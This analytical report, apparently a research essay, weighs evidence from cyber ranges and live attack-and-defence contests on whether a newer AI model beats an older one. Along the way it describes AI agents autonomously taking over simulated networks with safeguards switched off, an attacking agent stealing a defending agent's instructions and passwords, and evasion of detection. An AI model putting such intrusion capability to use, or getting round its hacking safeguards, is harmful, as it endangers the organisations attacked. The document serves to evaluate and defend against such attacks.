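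The result changes if the two searches overlap. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that automated tools may find more of the same flaws than human experts do, and they show that this favours the defender. In the extreme case, the newer model finds everything the older one finds and more. If both sides have the same model, the attacker has no flaws that the defender hasn't also found. But an attacker one generation ahead still has the extra flaws, 5 at the early stage and 20 at the late one, and the gap decides the contest at both stages.

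The formula assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, but developers ship new code constantly. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that defence wins in the long run only if defenders find most flaws faster than new ones appear. The formula also counts a flaw as closed once the defender has found it, which ignores the patch gap. If developers caught flaws before release, as Buterin hopes they will, that would solve both problems for new software, but not for the old equipment that hospitals tend to keep for years.

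### Where the two views part

People on both sides accept that newer models are better and that defenders can prepare. Their real disagreements come down to five questions.

1. Does one generation turn failure into success? If most networks resemble the one AISI tested, being one release behind is dangerous whatever else a defender has. If success usually rises as gradually as the scores Meserole cites, neighbouring generations will mostly get similar results.

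2. Does a defender's position make up for a weaker model? *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) interprets one set of live contests as "an equilibrium, not an attacker runaway", and reports that a small model matched a frontier model's defensive results. The answer may well be yes for a software company and no for a hospital.

3. Does the first side to find a flaw win? A lead of a few weeks is worth most when both sides' models find the same flaws, since the newer one simply gets there earlier. If they find different flaws, each side has discoveries that the other lacks and a newer model changes less. Either way, a defender who finds a flaw first gains nothing until users install the patch.

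4. Does the pattern hold outside computing? Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it does for missiles. If each interceptor has an even chance of a hit and the defender fires two at every incoming missile, a quarter get through, so 4 missiles produce one hit and 40 produce ten. Adding interceptors in proportion never closes the gap, because they would get in each other's way before they formed a solid wall. In biology, Pilz and colleagues warn, a very capable model may fail to find a cure for a toxin designed by a somewhat weaker one. The newer model would then lose. Buterin is more optimistic about airborne disease, where he estimates that better air, rapid testing and stronger immunity could together cut transmission by a factor of 10 to 20.

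5. Which way is the lag moving? Buterin told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast, that steady exponential growth preserves the ratio between leader and follower. If abilities double every six months and the follower is three months behind, the leader stays about 1.4 times as capable. If the doubling time falls to one month while the lag stays at three, the leader becomes eight times as capable. Buterin's worst case is a single breakthrough that the leader can immediately use to find all the others. The measured lags between models bear on which of these is happening.

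## Attack tests without a live defender: capture-the-flag and simulated networks

The two sides disagree about whether a one-generation advance turns failure into success, and this is the easiest of their disputes to test because nobody has to run a defender.

### Capture the flag

In the most common kind of CTF, organisers post a board of separate challenges and award points for each flag. Teams race one another, but the challenges never change in response to an attack, so each one is a static test. (The attack-and-defence form is a live contest.)

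AISI sorts its own CTF tasks into four difficulty levels. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert task before April 2025, and a year later Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of them. In *GPT-5.5 Ties Claude Mythos in Enterprise Cyber Attack Tests, AISI Finds*, gentic news summarised AISI scores that cover a single release step. GPT-5.4 solved 52.4% of the expert tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 71.4%. Mythos Preview scored 68.6% in that comparison, a few points below its earlier result, so small differences on this test probably mean little.

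Odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are a convenient way to compare such steps. GPT-5.4's odds on an expert task were about 1.1 and GPT-5.5's were about 2.5, so one step multiplied the odds by 2.3. That is a clear lead, but the older model still solved about half the tasks.

Easier tests now separate the best models only when testers limit the models' tokens. AISI also times human experts on a set of narrow hacking tasks to track how quickly the length of task that models can handle is growing. The six longest tasks take an expert eight hours or more. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt under a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time under that limit, and the sixth every time without it. AISI keeps the limit partly because success rates without it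 are too high to measure anything.

A saturated test can hide a capability gap between models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39.0% on a version that contains only flaws from the previous three months. Two models that both score 100% on the original could have very different scores on the newer version.

### Competitions between people who use AI

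*The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) describes the same saturation in human events. At Insomni'hack, one of the 2025–26 competitions studied, the top team used AI to solve 27 of the 30 challenges. The remaining three all depended on something outside the computer. Organisers had to hand out one physically because it was about eight gigabytes, another ran on a games console that somebody had to play by hand, and the last required players to talk the organisers into something.

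Organisers of a beginners' event told the Warwick team that language models weren't much help and that the event needed no AI policy. Afterwards, as an experiment, the team ran an agent on the event's challenges, and it solved twenty of them in under ten minutes.

Players told Macaulay and colleagues that performance jumped around January and February 2026. The researchers think this follows the growth of context windows, the amount of text a model can take in at once, more closely than any single model release. By then some models could hold a whole challenge, its source code and a long record of tool output together. But Claude Opus 4.6 also came out that February, so the effect of larger context windows is hard to separate from that of the models themselves, and the study rests on observation and three interviews. Its account of software harnesses is better supported, because results on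 earlier benchmarks also improved in every category when models could use tools.

Money matters in these events too. One team reportedly spent about $8,000 on model credits at a European competition in October 2025. If several teams can solve nearly every challenge, the ranking depends on who solves them first and who solves one of the last few. A newer model could then decide the ranking with a fairly small speed advantage, even if it solved no more challenges than an older one.

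### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

CTF challenges test one skill at a time, while a real intrusion requires many in sequence. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. A second simulation, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In both, the attacker starts with access to the network, and nobody defends it.

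| Model | Full takeovers of The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | not solved |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not solved |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | not solved |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

A checkpoint is a saved state of a model during its development, so the last two rows are the same model at different stages. AISI notes that such revisions can change its estimates without any new release. Defining a generation by product name could therefore miss a real improvement. The Last Ones provides only thin evidence of improvement between these two checkpoints. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and succeeded nine times in total, the successes would split at least as unevenly as 6 and 3 more than a third of the time. Cooling Tower is stronger evidence of progress, because the earlier checkpoint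 got stuck in the ordinary office network and did not reach the industrial equipment.

Average progress is a better guide than full takeovers because every run contributes to it. AISI found that Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, while the first Mythos Preview completed an average of 22. A single lucky run could already make up that difference. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's earlier paper on the two ranges, reports that the best single run by any of seven older models also reached 22 steps.

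The steps also differ in length. Those 22 steps are about two thirds of the total, but the paper counts them as about 6 hours of expert work out of an estimated 14 for the whole range (AISI later estimated 20 hours). A run that completes them has therefore done less than half of the work.

Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were about two months apart, but the step between them was not routine. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* notes that Anthropic thought Mythos Preview dangerous enough to start a programme of more than $100 million to secure important software. The step from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 is more like an ordinary release. GPT-5.4 never completed The Last Ones in its ten runs, and GPT-5.5 completed it three times, a difference that chance alone would produce about one time in five.

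### How much budget makes up for a generation

An attacker with an older model can let it work for longer. AISI's paper measured what this buys by running models on budgets of up to 100 million tokens. Progress grew with the logarithm of the budget, which means that each tenfold increase added roughly the same number of steps:

steps = a + b × log₁₀(T),

where T is the number of tokens, a depends on the model, and b is the number of steps that a tenfold increase buys.

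Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps on 10 million tokens and about 16 on 100 million, so its b is about 6. To catch up with a model that is Δ steps ahead at the same budget, it needs to multiply its budget by

m = 10^(Δ/b).

Mythos Preview was 6 steps ahead at 100 million tokens, so m is 10^(6/6), or 10. Opus 4.6 would need about a billion tokens to get as far on average. AISI rounded both averages, which come from only ten runs. A true gap of 5 steps would make the multiple about 7, and a gap of 7 would make it about 15. The estimate also extends the line well past the largest budget AISI tried, although AISI expects performance to keep improving beyond it.

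An ordinary release adds much less. With 10 million tokens, the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o in August 2024 to 9.8 for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, or about 0.45 steps a month. At that pace, a model released ten weeks after another completes about one more step, and with the same b, an attacker could make up the difference by using about one and a half times as many tokens. Progress has been faster since February, so the multiple today is probably higher, between one and a half and the tenfold estimate for Mythos.

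GPT-6 Astra's tokens cost 2.5 times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, so an attack that used ten times as many tokens on Sol would cost only four times as much. A criminal group seeking a ransom from a hospital could easily afford that. The longer attack also needs no extra skill, since the operator just lets the model run.

This may not always work, because the formula uses the same b for every model, when b actually varies. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, GPT-4o's progress on The Last Ones levels off early, while the newest models climb steeply past a million tokens. AISI also finds that recent models gain most from large budgets. When both sides have large budgets, the newer model therefore pulls further ahead, and a model several generations old may never catch up.

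A task can also depend on one insight that the older model never has. Xint, a company that sells AI tools for finding software flaws, tested seven publicly available models on a serious flaw in V8, software that browsers use to run web pages' code. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports that the best model from eight months earlier spent $350 and 25 hours without finding it, while a newer one found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. Eight months is several generations, and this is one flaw in a vendor's own test, but it shows that an older model can fail even with about 80 times the spending.

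### Zero Energy

Zero Energy, which AISI first used in November, simulates the office network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. Unlike The Last Ones, a weak network with a route that AISI planted for models to find, it has no planted route. AISI built it over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, following many standard defensive practices, and the NCSC reviewed the design. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as finding out whether a model can discover and exploit a way through such a network by itself.

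AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the result that prompted the NCSC's warning. The run counts, times and costs in the table come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
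| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated fault in the computing infrastructure cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The five hours reported in headlines was the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50.

The first release step raised the success rate from zero to 100%. The second couldn't raise it any further, but it cut the time by nearly two thirds and the cost by about 60%. The general indices put GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra close together, so they would not have led a buyer to expect the jump from zero to 100%.

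Eleven successes in a row are good evidence of a high success rate on this network. A model that succeeded 76% of the time would manage such a streak only about once in twenty attempts, so the true rate is probably higher. The streak is much weaker evidence about networks in general, because a flaw in this one that GPT-6 Astra reliably spots and GPT-5.6 Sol reliably misses would produce the same results.

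Some evidence suggests a more general improvement. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the Astra models treated the network as a research problem, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this on its ranges before. These abilities should carry over to other networks.

Other conditions of the test affect how much it says about real attacks:

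- AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking. A state that stole the model could do the same, but a criminal with an ordinary subscription would have to get around them.
- A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. They had no login details, but they effectively began with a foothold inside.
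- The network had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding.
- It was smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users, which leaves fewer ways in and less to search. The models also had no internet access.

The configuration mistake inflates the absolute result but hardly affects the comparison, since GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start and still failed. Because of the mistake, it is unclear whether either Astra model could have broken in from outside. If neither could, there would be no gap between the generations for an attacker without a foothold. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

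Thesis9 also reports AISI's caution that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. By the estimates from The Last Ones, an attacker with the older model might need less than twice the budget to make up for an ordinary release step, and about ten times the budget for a very large one. Sol may have failed because it was a few hundred dollars short, or because no budget would have been enough. A run at ten times the budget would help to show which.

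### A second set of tests on the same two models

Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI to evaluate GPT-6 Astra, compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol on many more targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers three sets of tests. FrontierCyber uses current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. CyScenarioBench requires a complete attack in several stages. The Atomic Challenges test single skills in three areas, shown in the last three rows of the table.

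| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber (226 challenges) | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

On FrontierCyber, GPT-6 Astra's odds of success are about 3.5 times those of GPT-5.6 Sol, and on CyScenarioBench they are about 3.9 times. Both gains are larger than the one from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 on AISI's expert tasks, but GPT-6 Astra still fails most FrontierCyber challenges. Irregular sorts these challenges by predicted difficulty, and neither model solved any in the top category, Elite. The predictions are rough, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges (17%) than on Easy ones (14%).

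GPT-6 Astra is far better than its predecessor at finding ways in, but its score for evasion, or avoiding detection, is almost the same. Evasion is the skill an attacker needs most when somebody is watching. Maschmeyer expects AI to be bad at it, though both models succeed about half the time.

Irregular also reports that GPT-6 Astra had no success against fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with its perfect record on Zero Energy. The two organisations may well mean different things by "hardened". Zero Energy follows good practice for a company network and gave the models an accidental foothold, while Irregular may use a stricter standard. A hospital with an average security budget is probably more like Zero Energy than Irregular's hardened targets, and may be less well protected than Zero Energy.

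### What changes when somebody is watching

A step that multiplies the odds of success on separate tasks by 3 or 4 doesn't obviously explain a jump from no successes to eleven out of eleven. Part of the explanation may be that an attacker can keep trying when no one is there to stop it.

Suppose an intrusion has twenty stages. At each stage, the older model succeeds in 10% of its tries, and the newer one, with 3.5 times the odds, succeeds in 28%. The attacker moves on as soon as one try works, and fails if it runs out of tries at any stage. If the tries are independent, the chance of completing the intrusion depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets at each stage.

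| Tries allowed at each stage | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 47% |
| 20 | 7% | 97% |
| 40 | 74% | over 99% |
| 60 | 96% | over 99% |

With 20 tries, the newer model nearly always succeeds and the older one nearly always fails, which is roughly what AISI saw on Zero Energy. The older model matches the newer one if it gets about three times as many tries. The one-generation gap makes almost no difference at either end of the table.

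An attacker on an undefended network can keep trying until its budget runs out, but a live defender can end the attack sooner. In this example, a security team that reacted after three failures would stop both models, however far apart they were on the static test, while a team that reacted after twenty would stop only the older one.

The evasion scores suggest something similar. If getting through a watched network took five evasions in a row, each with the success rate Irregular measured, GPT-5.6 Sol would succeed 3.5% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 3.8%. Being better at breaking in would help little if the intruder still got caught. The real figures could differ a good deal. AISI notes that its early ranges had no penalty for setting off alerts, and a model with no reason to avoid detection may not show how well it can.

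A live defender could also widen a gap between models that the static test misses. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both have perfect records on Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra is faster. If each broke into the hospital's network at 6 p.m. on Monday and worked at its median speed, GPT-6.2 Astra would finish at about 9:30 a.m. on Tuesday, while the security staff were reading the overnight alerts. GPT-6 Astra would need until Wednesday lunchtime, giving the staff more than a full working day to find it. The newer model could therefore succeed where the older one fails.

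Epoch AI quotes a sceptical argument about Mythos, which is that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking tests and its launch didn't lead to a catastrophe. This is a fair reason not to treat static scores as forecasts. But the lack of a catastrophe doesn't show that defenders would have beaten the model, because safeguards or a lack of willing attackers could also explain it.

All of these tests also leave out half of the crossed test, because they change the attacker's model but keep the target fixed. They can't show what a defender gains by upgrading. On Zero Energy, a team could have GPT-6 Astra search the network for the defender, fix whatever it found, and then have GPT-6.2 Astra attack. If the newer model still got in every time, being one generation behind would look dangerous even for a careful defender. If it usually failed, the hospital could do much to protect itself with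 the older model, provided it ran that model before an attack.

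## Attacking and defending agents in the same network

The Zero Energy tests never had an older model protect a network from a newer one. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., April 2026), by a team led by the Spanish security company Alias Robotics, came fairly close to that experiment. An AI agent attacked a series of simulated networks, first with no defender and then while a second agent defended them. The attacker always ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The defender ran on either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a small model that Alias Robotics built for customers who can't send their data to an outside provider.

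The model alias2-mini is a very weak attacker. MHBench, the study's main set of test networks, has eight networks of 2 to 30 machines each, with 164 flags in all. Given an hour on each undefended network, Opus 4.6 captured 67 flags and alias2-mini captured none. On Dante, a commercial training network with 27 flags, Opus 4.6 captured 14 and alias2-mini captured 1. Opus 4.5, one generation older than Opus 4.6, captured 8 at best, though technical failures cut short most of its runs. Nobody tested Opus 4.5 as a defender.

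The defence results therefore involve a gap much wider than one generation, which makes them most useful as a limiting case. If a defender as weak as alias2-mini can hold off Opus 4.6 on some network, a defender one release behind probably can too.

### Covering every machine

The defender starts with a map of the network, administrator passwords for every machine and access to the monitoring tools, while the attacker starts with an address and has to discover the rest. The table shows how many flags the attacker captured in an hour on two MHBench networks when the defender covered different numbers of machines.

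| Network | Defender's model | No defender | One machine defended | Every machine defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines, 6 flags | Opus 4.6 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 machines, 6 flags | alias2-mini | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 30 machines, 30 flags | Opus 4.6 | 20 | 18 to 21 | 0 |
| 30 machines, 30 flags | alias2-mini | 20 | 18 to 20 | 0 |

The outcome of these sessions depended on which machines the defender protected, and the defender's model made almost no difference. The larger network has ten web servers with the same flaw, public since 2017, so a defender that fixes one leaves nine vulnerable. On the smaller network, the defender secured its web server within five minutes, but the attacker got in through an identical one beside it.

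The researchers covered every machine by either putting an agent on each one or giving a single agent administrator access to all of them. The defenders' routine tasks were to restrict remote logins, close ports and remove known weak points. alias2-mini finished in 3 to 5 minutes and Opus 4.6 in 4 to 15. The attacker needed at least 22 minutes to reach its first flag even without a defender, so both defenders had time to spare.

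These sessions are almost a crossed test, because an attacker that gets nothing from an undefended network will presumably get nothing from a defended one. With one machine defended, downgrading the attacker to alias2-mini would change the winner, but upgrading the defender to Opus 4.6 doesn't. With every machine defended, neither change affects who wins. A hospital with a network like this should defend all its machines before it pays for a better model.

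The perfect defences included firewall rules that, on the 30-machine network, made every server unreachable. The researchers scored captured flags but not whether the servers still worked. A hospital that protected its patient records this way would probably also stop its doctors from reading them.

Small differences between sessions also mean little. In one arrangement, the defender was placed on a database that the attacker never reached. The attacker got its first flag after 26 minutes when Opus 4.6 was defending and after 51 minutes when alias2-mini was. Neither defender could have affected these times much, so runs of the same attack evidently differ a lot by chance.

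### Two larger networks

The researchers then used two exercises from CYBER RANGES, a company that builds training networks for armed forces and governments. One imitates a technology company with about 20 machines, of which the attacker found 13. The other is a military intelligence exercise with about 15 machines split between a healthcare provider and a government agency. Each defender had 30 minutes to prepare before the attack.

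| Network | Defender | Length of attack | Machines the attacker controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | none | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| Company | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 |
| Company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Healthcare and government | none | about 48 h over several sessions | all |
| Healthcare and government | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | none |
| Healthcare and government | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | none |

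On the company network, the attacker beat both defenders using only default and reused passwords, without exploiting any software flaws. Opus 4.6 responded well at first, changing the passwords that people use to log in across the network and blocking more than 6,000 attempts to guess them. But it overlooked the monitoring system, where the factory passwords still worked. The attacker logged in there, found the defender's password-change commands in the logs, and read a new administrator password from them.

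alias2-mini noticed the intruder after about 20 minutes, while Opus 4.6 took two hours. It also removed a backdoor, left over from an earlier break-in that was part of the exercise, which Opus 4.6 had missed. But it changed no passwords, so the attacker's original route stayed open. It launched 66 agents in parallel, and most of their work had no bearing on the attack. Four hours in, one of them turned off password logins on the defender's own machine without setting up another way to log in, and alias2-mini locked itself out for the rest of the exercise. By then it hardly mattered. The attacker had stolen the passwords for the whole network after 1 hour and 44 minutes. Against Opus 4.6, that theft took about four and a half hours.

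The longer attack is better evidence for Opus 4.6 than the drop from 11 machines under the attacker's control to 6. An earlier undefended run also ended with only 6, because some workstations crashed. Both undefended runs finished in about five hours or less, so the twelve-hour attack stands out even though it happened only once.

Delay may also make an attacker worse. In sessions longer than eight hours, the attacker's notes outgrew its context window. It lost passwords it had found and repeated scans it had already run.

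The attacker won against both defenders, so the gap between them didn't decide this contest by the standard of the crossed test. The difference would still matter to the hospital, because an attack that starts at 10 p.m. and lasts under five hours is over before 3 a.m., while one that lasts twelve hours is still going when the people who run the network arrive for work.

On the healthcare and government network, both defenders kept the attacker out, but for different reasons. Opus 4.6 spent its half hour removing malware planted for the exercise and adding 17 firewall rules. It detected the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. The attacker spent the remaining six hours disguising its address and looking for other routes in, without success.

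alias2-mini put its firewall rules on its own machine instead of on the network's firewalls. It watched for Windows attack techniques while the attacker used Linux tools, and it monitored a part of the network where nothing was happening. It never detected the attack. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues credit the result mainly to protections that the network already had, such as strong passwords and limits on repeated login attempts.

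That explanation is probably incomplete. Opus 4.6 got past the same protections when nobody was defending the network. It compromised three firewalls in a first session of about four hours and everything else in later sessions. The run against alias2-mini ended after less than five hours, once the attacker had stopped making progress. With two days, as it had on the undefended network, it might well have got in.

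### Known fixes and judgement

alias2-mini was good enough where the job was a known list of fixes and it could finish them before the attacker arrived. It failed where the defender had to work out which of many possible actions would stop this particular intruder. Opus 4.6 was better at that, but it also missed the monitoring system. A later model might catch that kind of oversight. If it did, the company network would be a place where one generation of defender decides the contest.

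*BlueSTAR* (2026) describes a defence system from Northeastern University that deliberately makes a similar division. Fixed rules alone contain threats with known patterns, and a language model handles what the rules don't cover, such as stolen passwords, repeated break-ins and several attackers at once. The designers chose this partly because logs arrive faster than current models can read them. They report that the system successfully defended two live test networks against attacks that needed this kind of reasoning. Upgrading the model in such a system would improve only the part that reasons, so a hospital with good rules and an old model would be exposed mainly to less familiar attacks.

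Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues offer another explanation for alias2-mini's misdirected work. They wrote and tested the defender's instructions for Opus 4.6, then gave them to alias2-mini unchanged. This explanation is plausible because smaller models usually need more explicit instructions, and a rerun with adapted instructions would easily settle it.

Alias Robotics also has an interest in the answer, since it built alias2-mini and promotes the study. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* repeats the paper's headline result, that defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0 and 55%. That range excludes the sessions with one machine defended, in which the attacker still took 60 to 70% of the flags, and alias2-mini's defence of the company network, where the attacker took 11 of 13 machines. The paper reports these failures in detail.

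### Two copies of the same model

An attack-and-defence CTF penalises a defender that makes its own servers unreachable. Some of the same researchers had already run agents in this format. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, held 23 matches on Hack The Box, a platform for practising hacking. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable machines and had 15 minutes to protect their own and attack the other team's. Each team had one attacking and one defending agent, all running on Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the success rates over the 46 team entries.

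| What the team's agent achieved | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Attacker got into the opponent's machine | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defender patched a flaw and kept every service running | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and no intruder got in | 15.2% |

Defence did better in the first two rows, and a difference that large would occur by chance only about one time in fifty. The advantage disappeared once defenders had to keep their services up. Agents often took services down by changing settings unrelated to the flaw, such as the remote login configuration.

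The study does not prove that attack and defence are now equal. With 46 entries, the true difference between breaking in and patching without an outage could be anywhere from 14 points in the defenders' favour to 22 points in the attackers'. The tasks differed too, since the defender had full administrator access to its machine while the attacker started with an address. People also steered the agents when they got stuck.

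Although both teams used the same model, one won 9 of the 23 matches and the other won 2, with 12 draws. Captured flags decided only 3 of the 11 wins, and uptime points decided the other 8. Chance alone would produce a split that lopsided about one time in fifteen. The researchers did not vary the order in which they set up the agents, so the team with more wins may have had a small set-up advantage. If that team had been running a newer model, it would have been natural to credit the model for its wins.

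The same group's *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025), a collection of security tests, also includes matches between different models. These set alias1, another Alias Robotics model, against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each pair competed on ten machines for 20 minutes, using the same software harness.

| Opponent of alias1 | alias1 won | Tied | alias1 lost |
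|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Ten machines are too few to rank these models, and the most frequent result was a tie. Most attacks failed, and when neither side can break in, a gap in attacking ability does not show up in the results. The 2025 ties are therefore weak evidence about contests between the much stronger attackers of 2026.

### A newer model and its predecessor against the same rivals

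机器之心's *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), a Chinese technology news article, describes a larger live contest, CyberArena. Researchers from 2077AI, UC Berkeley and other institutions entered twelve combinations of model and harness and ran 466 valid matches. In each match, two agents attack and defend simultaneously for three 20-minute rounds. Patches carry over to later rounds, so an attacker can't rely on the same exploit all match. Each side's score gives equal weight to the rounds in which it captured the opponent's flag, the rounds in which it kept its own, and whether its services kept working.

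GPT-5.6 Sol came first with 78.6 points and won 83% of its matches. Claude Opus 5 came second with 73.8 points and won 86%. No other entrant won more than 59%.

Unlike the earlier contests, CyberArena includes two neighbouring generations from one developer in the same harness. Opus 5 scored 8.8 points more than Opus 4.8. If both kept their services running equally well, that lead means Opus 5 captured flags in about 13% more of the rounds and kept its own flags in about 13% more. Gemini 3.7 Flash also finished 6.5 points ahead of Gemini 3.5 Flash.

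The win rates allow a rough estimate in Elo points. Turning the Elo formula round, a win rate of w implies a lead over the average opponent of

D = 400 × log₁₀(w/(1 − w)).

Opus 5's 86% win rate corresponds to a lead of 315 points over its opponents, and Opus 4.8's win rate of at most 59% to a lead of 63 points or less. The difference of at least about 250 points would be enough for Opus 5 to win roughly four out of five matches against Opus 4.8. This estimate ignores draws and assumes that the two models faced similar opponents, which may not be true because the organisers chose pairings for how much they expected to learn from them. Still, it is some of the best evidence that one generation can produce a clear favourite in a live contest.

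This was one of the larger recent Claude Opus steps on Epoch's index, and a smaller step might have changed the results far less. Opus 5 was also the most expensive entrant, averaging $30.60 a match, so higher spending may account for some of its lead. The open-weight GLM-5.3 came third for $4.70 a match, 3.5 points ahead of Opus 4.8.

The live format showed differences between the models that a static test did not. GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.3 could all solve the same 30 challenges when nobody was defending, but their success rates on those challenges fell once opponents began patching. By the third round, GPT-5.6 Sol was capturing flags 52% of the time, Opus 4.8 37% and GLM-5.3 35%.

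Much of the lead came from speed. In the first round, GPT-5.6 Sol installed its first patch after a median of 2.3 minutes, while the other entrants took between 3.9 and 12.3 minutes. After losing a flag in one round, it lost another in the next round 44% of the time, compared with an average of 62% for the others.

In one match between GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol captured a flag after 42 seconds and patched its own service half a minute later. Opus 4.8 found the same flaw and two variants, but it combined all three fixes and didn't install them until almost 19 minutes into the round, long after GPT-5.6 Sol had taken the flag. Opus 4.8's work was more thorough, but it lost all three rounds without capturing a flag.

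This helps explain why the defender's model hardly mattered on MHBench but mattered a lot in CyberArena. On MHBench the attacker needed at least 22 minutes to reach a flag, and both defenders had locked everything down before then. In CyberArena nobody got a head start and an attack could succeed within a minute, so the faster side often won. The 30 minutes defenders had on the two larger networks is longer than a CyberArena round. With that much warning, even the slowest entrants would normally have had a patch in place before the first attack, though a patch that broke the service or missed the flaw wouldn't have helped.

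The comparison suggests that being a generation behind hurts the hospital most when a flaw is new to everyone and both sides start working on it at the same time, and least when the flaw is old and the hospital has had time to deal with it. CyberArena doesn't test the hospital's position exactly, because every entrant both attacks and defends. Entrants can make up for their losses by attacking others, but a hospital can't.

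### Harnesses, opponents and missing pairings

Some of the difference between entrants in a live contest comes from software other than the model. Macaulay and colleagues compared published results on several CTF benchmarks and found that adding an agent harness improved a model's results more than moving up a model generation did. CyberArena's entrants used different harnesses, including Codex for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Code for Opus 5, so its ranking reflects both the model and the harness. The comparison between Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 avoids this problem because both ran in Claude Code.

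A separate set of CAIBench matches has the same difficulty, because each model used its own harness. On two easy machines, alias1 in Alias Robotics' harness took 69.6% of the points on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code took 42.6%, although Sonnet 4.5 had done better on the static CTF challenges. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues also say that alias1 scored 2.6 times as much as the next best agent. That figure overstates the lead because it compares alias1's best scores from four matches with each rival's scores from one.

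A defender's results also depend heavily on the attacker. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) audits a simulated network-defence benchmark in which scores are penalties, so a score closer to zero is better. One unchanged defender averaged −187 against the benchmark's standard attacker, about −99 against an easier one and −1,116 against the most destructive. A defender that looks safe against one model's style of attack may do badly against another's, even if the two attackers score the same on a static test.

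The attackers in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* were probably easier to catch than a skilled human team. They had instructions to move slowly and blend in with normal traffic, but their scanning and password guessing gave the defenders thousands of alerts. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues accept that their results probably overstate how well the defenders detect intruders. A newer attacking model wouldn't necessarily be harder to detect, since Irregular found almost no improvement in evasion between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

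In a live contest, the attacker can also target the defending agent. In an early run, both agents worked from the same computer, where the attacker found the defender's instructions, including the administrator passwords, and used them to get past its defences. The researchers then moved the agents onto separate machines and told the attacker to leave the defender's machine alone, but real intruders would have no such instruction. An AI defender with administrator access to a whole hospital would be among the most valuable targets on the network.

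Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a report for the RAND research institute, that useful tests now probably need active defenders, because simpler settings have become too easy for AI agents. They warn that tests with active defenders are much more complex and expensive to build, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill.

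Military exercises could supply some of those defenders. *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an exercise in Estonia that uses AI agents alongside human teams. If the organisers of such an exercise gave otherwise similar teams models of different ages and compared their scores, they could learn how much a newer model adds to a group of skilled people, which none of the contests between agents can measure.

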